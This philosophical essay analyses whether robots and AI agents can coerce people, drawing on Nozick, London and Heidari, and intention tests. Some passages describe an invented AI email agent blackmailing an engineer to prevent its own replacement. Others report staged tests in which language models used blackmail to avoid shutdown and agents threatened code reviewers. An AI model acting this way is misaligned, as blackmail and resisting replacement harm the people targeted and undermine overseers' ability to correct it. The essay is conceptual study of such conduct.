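# Coercion by Artificial Agents: Definitions, Threats and Justification

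## What coercion is

Coercion is the use of threats or force to control what somebody else does. A robber who takes a wallet at gunpoint coerces his victim. On most views, a state that jails people for breaking its laws also uses coercion. Coercion matters in ethics and law because it seems to reduce a person's freedom, and with it her blame for what she then does. It can also invalidate consent, as when a patient agrees to an operation under threat. Yet few people think that a society could do without coercion altogether.

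In nearly everything philosophers have written about coercion, both the party applying pressure (the *coercer*) and the party under pressure (the *target*) are persons or groups of persons, such as states. Robots and AI systems can now make demands of people too, which raises the question of whether an *artificial agent* can be a coercer. An artificial agent here is a robot or software system that selects its own actions in pursuit of a goal, whether or not it has a mind. Answering the question first requires a fairly exact account of what a coercer does.

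### A technique and a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* begins with two "faces" of the concept. Coercion is a technique the coercer uses to get other people to do or not do things, and it is also a kind of reason that explains why the target acted as she did. For example, a robber threatens someone with a gun to get her wallet, and she would cite the gun to explain why she handed the wallet over.

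Coercion can be described as a change in the target's situation or as a technique the coercer uses. Both descriptions fit an ordinary robbery, but theorists tend to choose one. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts of the first kind "coercee-focused" ("coercee" is the literature's usual word for the target) and dates their dominance to a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The choice matters more when a machine is involved, because it is fairly easy to show that a machine has given somebody a reason to act but much harder to show that it was using a technique.

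### Nozick's conditions

Nozick's essay, called simply "Coercion", set the terms for almost all later analytic philosophy on the subject. He wanted a list of conditions such that coercion occurs whenever all of them hold and never otherwise. In the slightly simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, there are six. They describe a coercer who wants to stop the target from doing some particular act:

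1. Aim: the coercer aims to keep the target from choosing the act.
2. Communication: the coercer communicates a claim to the target.
3. Consequence: according to the claim, if the target does the act, the coercer will bring about something that makes doing it less attractive to the target than not doing it.
4. Credibility: the target finds the claim credible.
5. Compliance: the target does not do the act.
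6. Compliance because of the threat: part of the target's reason for holding back is to make it less likely that the coercer will bring the consequence about.

A robber who says "Your wallet, or I'll shoot" meets every condition for coercion. He wants to prevent the victim from keeping her wallet. He states his threat, and she understands it. She would rather lose the money than be shot, and she believes that he means it. She hands over the wallet to avoid being shot.

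Some of this looks fussy until one sees the cases that the conditions have to deal with. Take the sixth. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a victim who thinks the gun is a fake but feels sorry for the robber and gives him the money anyway. The robber made a threat and got what he demanded, and still he coerced nobody, because the threat did no work. (Not everyone agrees that coercion requires the target to give way at all; the fifth condition is the most disputed of the six.)

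*Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, discusses another case from Nozick's essay. Somebody shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot. The hearer notices a loose rock hanging overhead, takes the shout for a friendly warning about the rock, and stops. He stopped because of a threat, but he never knew that anyone had threatened him. Nozick's full list of conditions therefore requires the target to recognise the threat as a threat. The handout suggests that this requirement may be superfluous, since a threat that nobody takes as a threat has arguably failed to be one, much as a warning fails if the person it was meant for never hears it.

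Another case shows that the threatened consequence has to be bad for the target. "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" may well silence a talkative visitor, who sees no point in speaking to someone who cannot hear. Nozick concludes that the speaker has not coerced the visitor, who would suffer nothing by carrying on, and adds the condition that the target must stand to be worse off for disobeying. The situation used for this comparison is called the *baseline*, and the question of which baseline to use has generated more literature than any other part of the analysis.

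The credibility condition concerns only what the target believes, so a robber with an empty gun meets it as fully as one with a loaded gun. Nozick accepts that a successful bluff is therefore coercion, even though the victim could have walked away unharmed. Because coercion depends on what the target believes, he also distinguishes it from lack of freedom in general. If the police are certain to catch and punish a man who tries to rob a particular bank, then on Nozick's view he is not free to rob it, but if he does not know this, nobody has coerced him into staying away.

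The first condition, the aim, gives the most trouble, and it will matter most in the case of machines. Nozick's counterexample involves researchers who threaten a subject without intending the subject to comply. The handout gives a less strange one. A robber has bet that his next victim will refuse to pay. He would prefer to win the bet, but he really will kill her if she keeps the money, so she pays. She still seems to have been coerced, even though he hoped she would refuse. Coercion therefore cannot require a desire for compliance. Nozick's weaker replacement is that part of the coercer's reason for deciding to bring about the consequence must be that it makes refusal worse for the target.

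Under this repair, the coercer no longer has to want the target to give in, but he still has to decide on something for a particular kind of reason. Anything that has no reasons therefore fails the new condition, just as it failed the old one.

### The older view, which includes force

On Nozick's account, a policeman who drags a protester off the road has not coerced him, because the policeman made no proposal and the protester made no choice. Most earlier writers would have counted this use of force as coercion. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, described coercion as a kind of necessity that one agent imposes on another, so that the second cannot do otherwise, and he tied the coercive power of a city's governor to the governor's ability to kill and maim. The jurist Hans Kelsen, writing in 1934, counted the detention of suspects and the confiscation of property among the law's coercive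 acts. J. R. Lucas wrote in 1966 that one party coerces another either by using force against him or by determining his behaviour through the threat of force, and he took imprisonment as the paradigm.

Aquinas comes close to reversing the modern order of importance. His clear case of coercion is the man whom others drag along bodily, while a person who acts from fear of violence still acts voluntarily. *Treatise on Action*, a set of course notes on his ethics, explains that the frightened person directly wills the act as the way to avoid the evil he fears. Hobbes held a similar view of fear and concluded that promises extorted by it are binding.

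Philosophers who exclude direct force from coercion usually argue that a person under direct force does not act at all. H. J. McCloskey held that things happen to such a person, whereas the target of a threat does something. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that force and threats often go together. A prison holds people with both walls and penalties for attempting to escape, and it hardly matters for the prison's purposes which of them keeps a given inmate inside. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, tries to revive the older view, defining coercion as the use of superior power to enforce decisions on others, by threats or by direct force.

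Kiener recognizes two kinds of coercion. In *physical* coercion, the coercer determines what happens to a person's body. In *volitional* coercion, the coercer arranges the person's situation so that she has to perform some act to avoid harm. Since 1969, philosophers who write "coercion" without an adjective have mostly meant the volitional kind.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation, bribery, force

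Coercion is easiest to distinguish from several related concepts when the goal stays fixed and only the method changes. Suppose a landlord wants a tenant out of her flat by Friday.

- He persuades her if he shows her a genuine surveyor's report that the ceiling is about to fall in.
- If he forged the report, he deceives her.
- He manipulates her if he keeps bringing up his sick mother, who could have had the room, until the tenant feels too guilty to stay.
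- He bribes her, in the loose sense of the word, if he offers her two thousand pounds to go.
- If he picks her up and carries her down the stairs, he uses bare physical force.
- He coerces her if he tells her that he will smash up her car unless she has left by Friday.

The surveyor's report and the danger to her car both give the tenant a reason to leave. But the ceiling was unsafe before the landlord mentioned it, whereas he created the danger to her car in order to make her leave. That purpose satisfies Nozick's weaker version of the aim condition. A person who merely reports bad news has not created the danger for that purpose, and so does not coerce, however frightening the news is.

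Unlike deception, a threat does not need to create a false belief. The landlord may be honest about the car. A bluff, however, is both a threat and a deception.

The tenant can refuse the two thousand pounds and be where she was before. This is why most theorists hold that offers do not coerce. A minority think that some offers do. Kiener reports David Zimmerman's example of an employer who offers someone a badly paid job while actively preventing him from finding work elsewhere. One could reply that any coercion here lies in preventing him from finding other work, and that the offer only takes advantage of it.

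Manipulation is the neighbouring concept least clearly separated from coercion. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places it among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls it both important and difficult to distinguish from other forms of power. Even the landlord's talk about his mother might not be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* allows that making people feel guilty might not count as manipulating them when what they wanted to do was seriously immoral. A rough distinction from coercion is enough here. The landlord works on the tenant's feelings about her choice and attaches no penalty to staying. The encyclopedia's entry on coercion excludes emotional manipulation by stipulation, along with mere disapproval and wheedling.

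### A robot at a gate

None of these examples has a machine as the coercer, but the following invented case does. A track crosses a private estate, and a wheeled robot with a mounted gun stands at the gate. The owner bought it from a security company and has had nothing to do with it since. No person is watching through its camera. One evening a walker comes up the track, and the robot's software detects her, turns the gun towards her and plays a sentence through a loudspeaker: "Turn back. If you pass this gate, I will shoot." She looks at the gun, believes what she has heard, and goes home by the road.

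Much of Nozick's list is easily satisfied. The walker received a claim in words she understood and took it as a threat. She found it credible, which is all that credibility requires, even if the gun was empty. Part of her reason for not passing the gate was to avoid being shot, so the sixth condition also holds if "the coercer" can refer to the robot. It would have failed if she had turned round because it began to rain. These conditions are easier to apply to a robot because most of them concern the walker. Communication is the exception, but a painted notice would have conveyed the same content without the paint meaning anything, which counts against the view that only a being that means something can communicate a claim.

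Whether the robot aimed to keep her out depends partly on how it works, which the description so far leaves open. If a motion sensor starts a recording whenever anything larger than a dog comes up the track, the only aims belong to the people who built the device and put it there. If instead the software compares several possible actions and selects this sentence because it predicts that walkers will retreat on hearing it, the robot has at least something that functions as an aim, and it would qualify as an artificial agent. It still might not satisfy Nozick's revised condition, under which the coercer must decide on the shooting partly *because* it makes passing the gate worse for her. The list of conditions cannot settle whether a prediction inside a program can be a reason in that sense.

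It is also unclear who would bring about the consequence. Under the third condition it is the coercer, and the sentence from the loudspeaker uses the word "I". If the walker had gone on and the gun had fired, the shot would have come from the robot. But a shot also comes from the robber's pistol, and nobody concludes that the pistol coerces people. Nozick's fuller wording includes a coercer who uses other means to bring about the consequence, so a gangster who sends a henchman still counts. On that reading, the owner might be the coercer and the robot his instrument. He never spoke to the walker and did not know that she existed, but he may have wanted everyone kept out, which would include her.

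Suppose instead that the owner bought the robot to guard against poachers, and its software began threatening walkers too, without anyone intending it. Then the owner is no longer a candidate for the coercer, and it is unclear whether there is another. According to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that only a person or a group of people can coerce, and that mere circumstances cannot. Anderson notes that both Nozick's tradition and the older one treat coercion as an agent's intentional act. If the robot is not the right kind of agent, the walker's case is more like turning back from a rockfall, even though she heard a demand, believed a threat and gave in for the same reason as any robbery victim.

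## How writers on AI define coercion by machines

Writers on computing and AI have mostly defined coercion only while defining persuasion or manipulation. Their definitions are short and differ on basic points, such as whether a machine can be the coercer. Three invented cases help illustrate the differences.

- *The paywall.* A newspaper's website shows a reader the opening of an article and asks her to subscribe before she can read the rest.
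- *The ransomware.* A program gets into a clinic's computers, encrypts the patient records and displays a demand: pay within a week or lose the records for good. Criminals wrote the program and will collect the money.
- *The emails.* A company gives an AI agent access to its email so that it can handle routine correspondence. The agent comes across a message in which an engineer plans to replace it on Friday, and other messages which show that she is having an affair. It writes to her that it will send these to her husband unless she cancels the replacement. Nobody at the company told it to do this or wanted it to.

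Nearly everyone would agree that somebody is coercing the clinic hit by ransomware and that nobody is coercing the reader who meets a paywall. The engineer in the email case is under the same pressure as any blackmail victim, but it is unclear who is coercing her. A useful definition should count the ransomware as coercion, exclude the paywall, and give some answer about the emails.

### Payment gates

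Early research on *persuasive technology*, meaning software and devices that change what people think or do, excluded coercion by definition. Fogg, who named the field "captology", defined persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without deception or coercion, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) recount in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. That definition excludes ransomware, which seems right, but it also partly excludes the many apps that mix encouragement with pressure.

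Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2018) restored coercion to the definition of persuasive technology, which they define as any information system that "proactively affects human behavior, in or against the interests of its users". The word "proactively" allows for a system that starts the influence itself. They class the payment gates of Slack and Candy Crush as coercive, but not the paywall of the Washington Post.

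That distinction is hard to maintain. All three products withhold something until the user pays, but every shop does this without coercing its customers, so coercion must require something more. Slack, a workplace messaging service, blocks access to a team's older messages on its free plan. Candy Crush, a phone puzzle game, makes players who run out of lives wait or pay. Both products arguably get people to depend on them before asking for money.

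The argument from dependence works fairly well for Slack. The team wrote the messages itself, may need them for its work, and cannot get them from a competitor. That makes Slack's gate a little like the ransomware, although nobody broke in and the team could have read the terms before it started. The argument does not work for Candy Crush, because a player who refuses to pay loses some time or plays something else. Someone who wants to read a particular investigation in the Post may not be able to find it elsewhere, and a newspaper with the only copy of a flood warning would belong in the same category as Slack if dependence is the test. Candy Crush would then belong with ordinary newspapers.

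A baseline distinguishes these cases better than dependence does. The clinic had its records before the ransomware arrived, so the demand leaves it worse off whether or not it pays. The newspaper's paywall does not leave the reader worse off, because the reader never had the article. The clinic is worse off on either a *predictive* baseline (what would normally happen) or a *moralised* one (what ought to happen), since it would normally have its records and ought to have them. The two baselines may give different results for Slack. A team on the free plan would normally lose access to its old messages, but one might think that people ought to have access to what they wrote.

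### One acceptable choice

Carroll and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher Allen Wood, who defines coercion as limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option. They add that coercion, unlike manipulation, leaves the target's capacity to decide intact. The criminals need the clinic's director to compare the ransom with the harm of losing the records and decide that paying is sensible, and she doesn't have to be confused or upset to do that. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this makes coercion attractive to those who use it, because the result is more certain.

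Other writers on AI use similar wording. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which it describes as a "forced restriction of the decision-making space". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Gabriel and colleagues on AI systems that act for their users, also draws on Wood to describe the extreme case, in which the threatened harm is so severe that the target stops deliberating.

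Under Wood's definition, the paywall is not coercive, because the reader can buy another newspaper or do without the article. Whether the ransomware coerces a clinic depends on the clinic's backups. A clinic without backups has only one acceptable choice, but a clinic that copied its records the night before can wipe the machines and carry on, so the same program with the same message does not coerce it. The engineer also has a second acceptable choice if her husband already knows.

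This seems reasonable where the threat fails, but less convincing where a mild threat succeeds. The tenant whose landlord threatens to smash up her car could park it at her sister's house. If that was an acceptable choice but she moved out because of the threat, it is odd to deny that the landlord coerced her.

The definition can also include acts that are not coercion. If one of a town's two pharmacists retires, his retirement leaves residents with only one acceptable place to buy medicine, but nobody would say that he coerced them into using it. The definition lacks what Nozick's aim condition was meant to supply, some connection between restricting people's choices and getting them to take the one that is left.

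### Hidden search results

Carroll and colleagues apply Wood's definition to search engines and other recommender systems, which determine the options their users see. If a user relies on those options, they write, the system "could be said to exert coercive power" over her when it hides results to serve its own objectives.

Suppose a traveller needs a hotel. Twenty have rooms, but the search engine makes more money from three of them and shows her only those. She picks the cheapest of the three. The engine influenced her decision, and it is understandable to call this a restriction of her choices, since an option she cannot discover is of no use to her.

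Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Carroll and colleagues use awareness to distinguish forms of influence. A person who is aware of the influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not. Influence that is hidden from her may be manipulation. The traveller does not know about the influence, so by this test she is a victim of manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* supports this reading, observing that people under coercion tend to be aware of it, unlike many victims of manipulation and deception.

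London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, would class the case as deception. Their examples of deception include keeping a person unaware that an option is available to her. This account fits the traveller's case better than Wood's definition does. She could have walked into any of the other seventeen hotels, which were still acceptable, but she chose among three because she had a false belief about what was available.

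The awareness test has its own weakness, because it covers some influence that is not coercive. A man who notices that an advertisement is influencing him, and resents it, is aware of the influence and does not assent to it. But he is not coerced, since he loses nothing by ignoring the advertisement. Coercion may usually involve awareness, but a definition of it still needs to include a threat.

The story would be closer to coercion if the engine told the traveller that it was holding back seventeen hotels and would show them only if she handed over her contact list. She would then know that results were being withheld, and she would face a demand. But this would be a payment gate that takes data instead of money, so the objections to calling payment gates coercive would apply to it too. The engine's position gives it the means to coerce people who have no other way to search, but it would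 do so by making demands, and hiding results is not a demand.

### Restricted options in symbols

London and Heidari offer the most exact of these definitions. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be. The model describes one person at a time. Without the subscripts, its main symbols are these:

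- *x* lists the person's resources, such as money and housing.
- *c* lists her characteristics, such as her eyesight and whether she has learned to read.
- *s* describes the society she lives in, including its roads, libraries and social norms.
- *f* is a way of using what she has.
- *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) is the outcome, a description of what she then does and is. If she reads library books, that is part of her *b*.
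- *Q* is the set of every *b* she could reach, which London and Heidari call her freedom.
- *v* rates each *b* against her considered life goals, with a separate rating for each goal.

London and Heidari compare the ratings goal by goal instead of adding them up, because they do not want to assume that a person's goals all fit on one scale. One outcome beats another only if it rates at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. The outcomes in *Q* that no other outcome beats are her best available lives, and they form the set *M*(*Q*, *v*).

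In coercion, a second person, *j*, uses force or a threat to make the target choose from a restricted set of outcomes. When *j* threatens to make her worse off if she chooses anything else, *j* proposes to replace her set of outcomes, *Q*, with a new set, *Q′*, that she regards as worse in some respect. London and Heidari add that *j* must have no independent right to impose this restriction.

To take the emails as an example, suppose the engineer has two goals, a better system at work and her privacy, each rated 1 if she gets it and 0 if not. Before the agent wrote to her, she could keep her secret whether she replaced it (1, 1) or left it running (0, 1). If the agent will do what it wrote, she can now either replace it and have her affair exposed (1, 0) or leave it running and keep her secret (0, 1). She has lost the outcome (1, 1), which was the only member of her *M*.

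London and Heidari have a general rule against this. An interaction is permissible only if, for every *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), the new set *Q′* contains some *b′* that rates at least as high as *b* on every goal. Neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) rates as high as (1, 1) on both goals, so this interaction breaks the rule. They expect serious coercion to almost always break it, since a threat works only if it affects something the target values. They also allow for trivial coercion, over matters like seating at an event.

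The model describes the engineer's predicament well but does not identify a coercer, because London and Heidari use "agent" only for human beings. Their ransomware example still fits the model, since the software restricts what the clinic can do and the criminals are *j*. The email case has no *j*, because no human being wanted the threat. The rule about permissible interactions does cover what AI systems do to people's options, so sending the messages could still break it. Oddly, the AI system's conduct would then be impermissible for the reason that coercion usually is, even though nobody would have coerced the engineer.

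If the newspaper used to be free, only the clause about rights distinguishes its paywall from the ransomware. The reader's *Q* once included reading the article and keeping her money, and the paywall removed that outcome. The ransomware likewise removed the outcome in which the clinic uses its records and keeps its money. But the newspaper has a right to charge for its work, while the criminals have no right to lock somebody else's files.

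This clause makes the definition *moralised*, meaning that a proposal is coercive only if it involves something wrongful. London and Heidari apply the clause inconsistently. In a footnote they write that prison officials may coerce inmates without acting wrongly, because the officials have a prior right to impose the restrictions. But if coercion requires the lack of such a right, the officials are not coercing anyone. The footnote is closer to ordinary usage, but without the clause the definition would not exclude the paywall.

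The clause is hardest to apply to online services that people cannot easily avoid. London and Heidari argue that, as job openings move online, a recruitment firm could exert coercive force by demanding sensitive personal information in return for access to them. The firm would presumably reply that it built the platform and may set its terms. Anyone who calls the firm coercive has to hold that its right to set terms weakens as people come to depend on it. Many people believe something like this about water companies, but it is a claim about rights that cannot be settled using the set notation.

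### What an AI system can threaten to do

Whether an AI system can coerce anyone also depends on what harm it can do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* concluded that the assistants of 2024 could not coerce people physically but might be able to do so psychologically. For example, a companion app could tell a lonely user that it will not speak to him tomorrow if he goes out tonight. The threat may also be implied, as it would be if the email agent wrote only that it had seen the engineer's messages and hoped to keep working with her. The report adds that threats are especially problematic when the party making them is much more powerful than the target.

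Two things have changed since. First, coercion by machines is no longer just a thought experiment. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites tests from 2025 in which language models in fictional companies used blackmail to avoid being shut down, and simulated wargames in which models made threats and acted on them. Because these situations were staged, they do not show how often models would do this in real use.

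The other change is that AI agents can use tools. An agent with access to a company's systems can file a complaint with the personnel department, notify a client of a delay or forward a private message. The engineer may lose her marriage or her job as a result. Such harm does not clearly fit a division of coercion into physical and psychological kinds, yet it is the kind that software can most easily do. The remark about physical coercion was about assistants, which have no bodies, and does not apply to an armed robot at a gate.

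Smith and colleagues include the power to do harm in their definition of coercion. They describe coercion as a process in which an agent alters the incentives attached to a target's options "by threatening and imposing costs". They follow the strategist Thomas Schelling in holding that coercion requires a "power to hurt", without which a threat is only a persuasive statement about consequences. This conflicts with Nozick, who counted a successful bluff as coercion. Suppose that the email agent cannot reach the husband, but the engineer believes that it can and gives in. Smith and colleagues would probably call this deception rather than coercion, since they define deception as influence through false information.

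Nozick's argument is stronger, because the engineer has the same reasons for giving in whether or not the agent can send the messages, and she would describe what happened to her in the same words. Schelling's requirement makes more sense in a safety test, where a model that can only bluff is less dangerous than one that can act.

Smith and colleagues evidently use "threatening and imposing" to mean that either is enough for coercion, because their list of coercive techniques has separate entries for conditional threats and for punishments meant as a demonstration. If coercion required both, the definition would exclude threats that succeed without being carried out, such as a robber's threat to shoot a victim who then hands over the wallet.

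### When the target is a machine

Smith and colleagues wrote their definition for cases in which both parties are AI agents. Most accounts of coercion require that the target would be worse off for refusing. This requirement is harder to apply to a language model than to a human, because it is not obvious what would make a model worse off.

Some writers on AI replace felt harm in the definition of coercion with damage to what they call functional dependencies. An AI agent has tasks to complete, tools it relies on and scores that measure its performance, and another agent can interfere with these in ways that the target is "motivated to avoid". For example, one agent submits faulty code and tells the agent reviewing it that it will file a complaint about slow reviewing unless the code passes. It is enough that the reviewer chooses its actions partly to keep complaints off its record, even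 if it wouldn't feel hurt by one.

The word "motivated" matters a great deal here. If the reviewer ignores its record, a complaint does it no harm, even though the company keeps a file of complaints under its name. One would therefore have to show that the target's choices respond to a score, as well as that an attacker can lower it. The tests leave room for doubt about this, since the reviewing agents never gave the threats as their reason for approving anything. Smith and colleagues also let agents threaten the career of a named person. That threat can influence a target only if the target gives some weight to what happens to people, much as a parent may give in to protect a child.

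Smith and colleagues had a good reason for not relying on awareness or autonomy, which researchers often use to classify influence over people. Whether an AI agent is aware of an influence, or has autonomy that somebody could undermine, depends on unsettled questions about AI minds. Costs and incentives are easier to observe. The approach excludes direct force, because Smith and colleagues count as influence only what works through the target's decision-making. Under this definition, an agent that deletes the reviewer and approves its own code has not coerced the reviewer. London and Heidari, by contrast, count force as one of the two means of coercion.

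Smith and colleagues' definition lacks a baseline. Its wording doesn't explain why a newspaper that charges a fee isn't coercing its readers, since the fee is a cost that alters their incentives. The same gap causes trouble in their own results. The most frequent punitive step that Anthropic's Claude models took was to log the code review as holding up the release, which Smith and colleagues call a routine step and "at most ambiguously coercive". Resolving the ambiguity would require a baseline, such as what the agent would have done anyway or what it was entitled to do.

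Some writers on AI use the word "coercion" even where there are no threats or penalties. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) sorts the strategies of language models into 31 aligned and 11 misaligned kinds. One kind, "Threats", covers using threats or negative consequences to influence behaviour. Another, "Belief Coercion", covers dictating what the other party should believe, for instance by asserting an exact probability or the decision they ought to reach, with no penalty for disagreeing. A doctor who tells a patient "You ought to have this operation" would meet this description. Pressing a conclusion on somebody without giving reasons may be a fault in a language model, but a person who can ignore it without penalty has not been coerced under any of the other definitions. Counts of "coercive" outputs from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

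The table compares the five main accounts. Where an account leaves a point open, the entry gives the nearest thing to an answer.

| Account | Who is the coercer? | Is intent required? | Is a threat required? | Must the target comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren | An information system | Not in the definition, which asks only that the system act proactively | No; a payment gate can be enough | The system must affect behaviour |
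| Carroll and colleagues, after Wood | Can be the AI system itself | Left open; the search engine serves its own objectives | No; leaving one acceptable choice is enough | Left open, though the coercer counts on the target taking the remaining option |
| *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | Can be the AI assistant | Left open | Yes, explicit or implied | Not for the influence to be a concern; likely success can be enough |
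| London and Heidari | A human being, with the AI system as a means | Implied; *j* steers the target towards what *j* favours | A threat or force, without a right to impose the restriction | Yes; *j* brings the target to choose from the restricted set |
| Smith and colleagues | An AI agent | Yes; the influence is strategic and deliberate | A threat or an imposed cost | Yes as worded, but the tests record attempts separately |

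## Whether a coercer must have intentions

Whether the email agent coerced the engineer may depend on whether software can intend anything, and people who deny that machines coerce usually do so on this ground. Their argument is short:

1. A coercer must aim to move somebody else's will.
2. Machines have no aims of their own.
3. So when a machine makes a demand, only its makers or users can be coercing anyone.

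Under this conclusion, a human is the coercer only if they had the relevant aim, as the criminals behind the ransomware did. Nobody had that aim in the engineer's case, so the conclusion implies that nobody coerced her.

### Why coercion seems to need an aim

Nozick put the coercer's aim first among his conditions, and later philosophers who reject much of his account have kept it. Grant Lamond, who defines coercion by what the coercer does, requires two intentions. The coercer must intend to change what the target does by pressuring her, and must propose to do something *because* she does not want it done. A landlord who merely mentions that he will paint the stairwell a colour his tenant loathes has not threatened her, but he has if he chose the colour because she loathes it and will drop the plan once she leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a bluffer proposes a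 harm without intending to do any. That seems right, so the required intention must concern how the target will react, which even a bluffer intends to influence.

In *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, Garnett (2018) explains why an aim might matter so much. He thinks coercion can be bad for people even when it violates none of their rights, because it subjects them to somebody else's will. When a coercer does this by threats, the target acts because she believes she has no other way to avoid something sufficiently bad. The coercer has acted to get her to do it, either by making that belief true or by giving her the belief when it is false. His reasons must also differ from hers. Someone who gives a painkiller to a person in agony leaves her little choice about taking it, but he wants what she wants, so his will is not foreign to hers.

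A machine might not meet the requirement that a coercer act in order to get the target to do something. Garnett imagines a traveller who mishears a highwayman, thinks the man has demanded something funny, and starts telling a joke. The traveller feels he is under the highwayman's control, but he is mistaken, because the highwayman didn't want a joke. Garnett writes, "One cannot be subject to a nonexistent will". *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (Lovett 2024) similarly describes a mugging as the subjugation of the victim's will to the gunman's. If nothing at the gate has a will, and no human had a relevant one, then the walker who turned back was as mistaken about her situation as the traveller was about his.

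### Aims that come from a programmer

Even a chess program is in some sense trying to win, so anyone who denies that machines have aims must mean aims of their own. *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* (Tollon 2019) sets out how Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, defends this position. A search engine, unlike a hammer, has a task built into it. Johnson is willing to call this a kind of intentionality, but she holds that it always derives from what the designers intended. She takes the same view of software that acts on someone's behalf, such as a trading platform that does the work of a stockbroker. Nobody specifies each step the platform takes, but people set the limits within which it operates.

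*The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon 2020) describes how Selmer Bringsjord argues for a similar conclusion using PERI, a robot in his laboratory. PERI could hold or drop a ball that represented the Earth. Either way, it was following its program, and a random element in the program would have made it unpredictable without giving it a choice. John Sullins replied that people's goals come from culture and education, so by this standard people have no aims of their own either. Simon sides with Bringsjord, arguing that no parent picks a child's genes one by one, whereas a programmer determines everything a robot can do.

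That may be true of PERI, but it is not true of a language model. The developers of a language model choose the training data and the scoring method, then let an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers that nobody selects individually, so by Simon's standard the model is closer to the child.

Training can also give a machine an aim that none of its makers had. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player has to collect a coin, which by default lies at the right-hand end of each level. Researchers trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin somewhere else. The agent ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers had wanted an agent that collected the coin, but they had trained one that ran to the right. The gate robot likewise has an aim that its owner does not share if the owner bought it to deter poachers and it threatens walkers.

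Johnson, Bringsjord and Simon mainly ask whether machines are *moral agents*, which can deserve praise or blame. Simon treats free will as a requirement for moral agency. But a coercer need not be a moral agent. A man in a psychotic episode who holds a knife to a nurse and demands her keys coerces her, though he may deserve no blame. A robber would still have coerced his victims even if his genes and upbringing had determined all his robberies in advance.

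A sceptic can still claim that a machine has no aims in any sense and only behaves as if it did. Sullins's account doesn't rule this out, because he counts a robot's act as intentional if it is "seemingly deliberate and calculated". Simon fairly objects that this criterion is too vague to show which acts qualify.

### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a definition of intention that is precise enough to apply. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still light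 the fire, so its destruction was a side effect.

For example, suppose the gate robot scores 10 points if the walker stays out and loses 1 point for using the loudspeaker, because the neighbours complain about the noise.

- If it makes the threat, she turns back and it scores 10 − 1 = 9.
- If it stays silent, she walks through and it scores 0.
- If it stays silent but something else guarantees that she turns back, it scores 10.

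In simplified symbols, the condition is

*EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed),

where *EU* is the expected score, *a* is the action taken, *a′* is the alternative and *o* is the outcome. Here 9 ≤ 10, so the robot intended to make the walker turn back. Suppose that the loudspeaker also startles a deer. Guaranteeing that the deer runs off would leave the score for silence at 0, which is less than 9, so the robot did not intend to startle the deer.

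Ward and colleagues refine this in two ways. First, their definition allows a set of outcomes, because sometimes no single outcome is reason enough to act. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but she would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. The set must contain nothing superfluous, because otherwise the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, would count as something she intended. Second, they restrict intentions to the circumstances in which the action makes a difference. If rain would have sent the walker home whatever the robot did, the robot did not intentionally cause her to turn back that evening.

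The definition covers means as well as ends. If the walker already believed that she would be shot for passing the gate, the robot would gain nothing by speaking, so by this definition it intended her to have that belief. This comes close to what Nozick and Lamond require. If the robot's predictions take account of what walkers dislike, it threatens to shoot her because she does not want to be shot, and it would choose something else for a walker who did not mind.

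Applying the definition directly requires knowing the agent's scores and beliefs, which outsiders rarely do. Ward and colleagues therefore add a test based on behaviour alone, which checks whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is made certain. They prove that the test agrees with the original definition if the agent always adapts in the best possible way and never chooses one course over another without a gain. The second assumption matters in practice. If the robot loses nothing by talking, it might keep threatening walkers who were already leaving, and the test would fail to detect its intention.

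### A tripwire, a gate and an inbox

A gun that fires when somebody touches a wire, with a notice beside it, fails the test because it works the same way whether or not the trespasser was about to leave. The person who set it up probably passes, since he would not have bothered if a river had kept everyone out. But he may be equally happy for trespassers to leave or to be shot. Nozick's researchers, who threatened a subject without caring how he responded, had the same attitude. Garnett answers that such people coerce their victims by physically confining them to two outcomes, rather than by threatening them into one.

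If the gate robot merely plays a recorded threat when its motion sensor detects something, it works like a tripwire and also fails. The version that predicts how walkers will respond may pass. Suppose it learns that a bridge beyond the gate has collapsed and that the walker is about to turn round anyway. If it keeps quiet, its earlier threats were a means of getting people to turn back.

A thermostat passes the test too, since it stops heating a room that is certain to stay warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural test may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent. But a coercer must intend to influence somebody's decision through her beliefs about what will happen if she refuses. A thermostat has no such intention, and few simple devices adjust their behaviour to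 what people believe.

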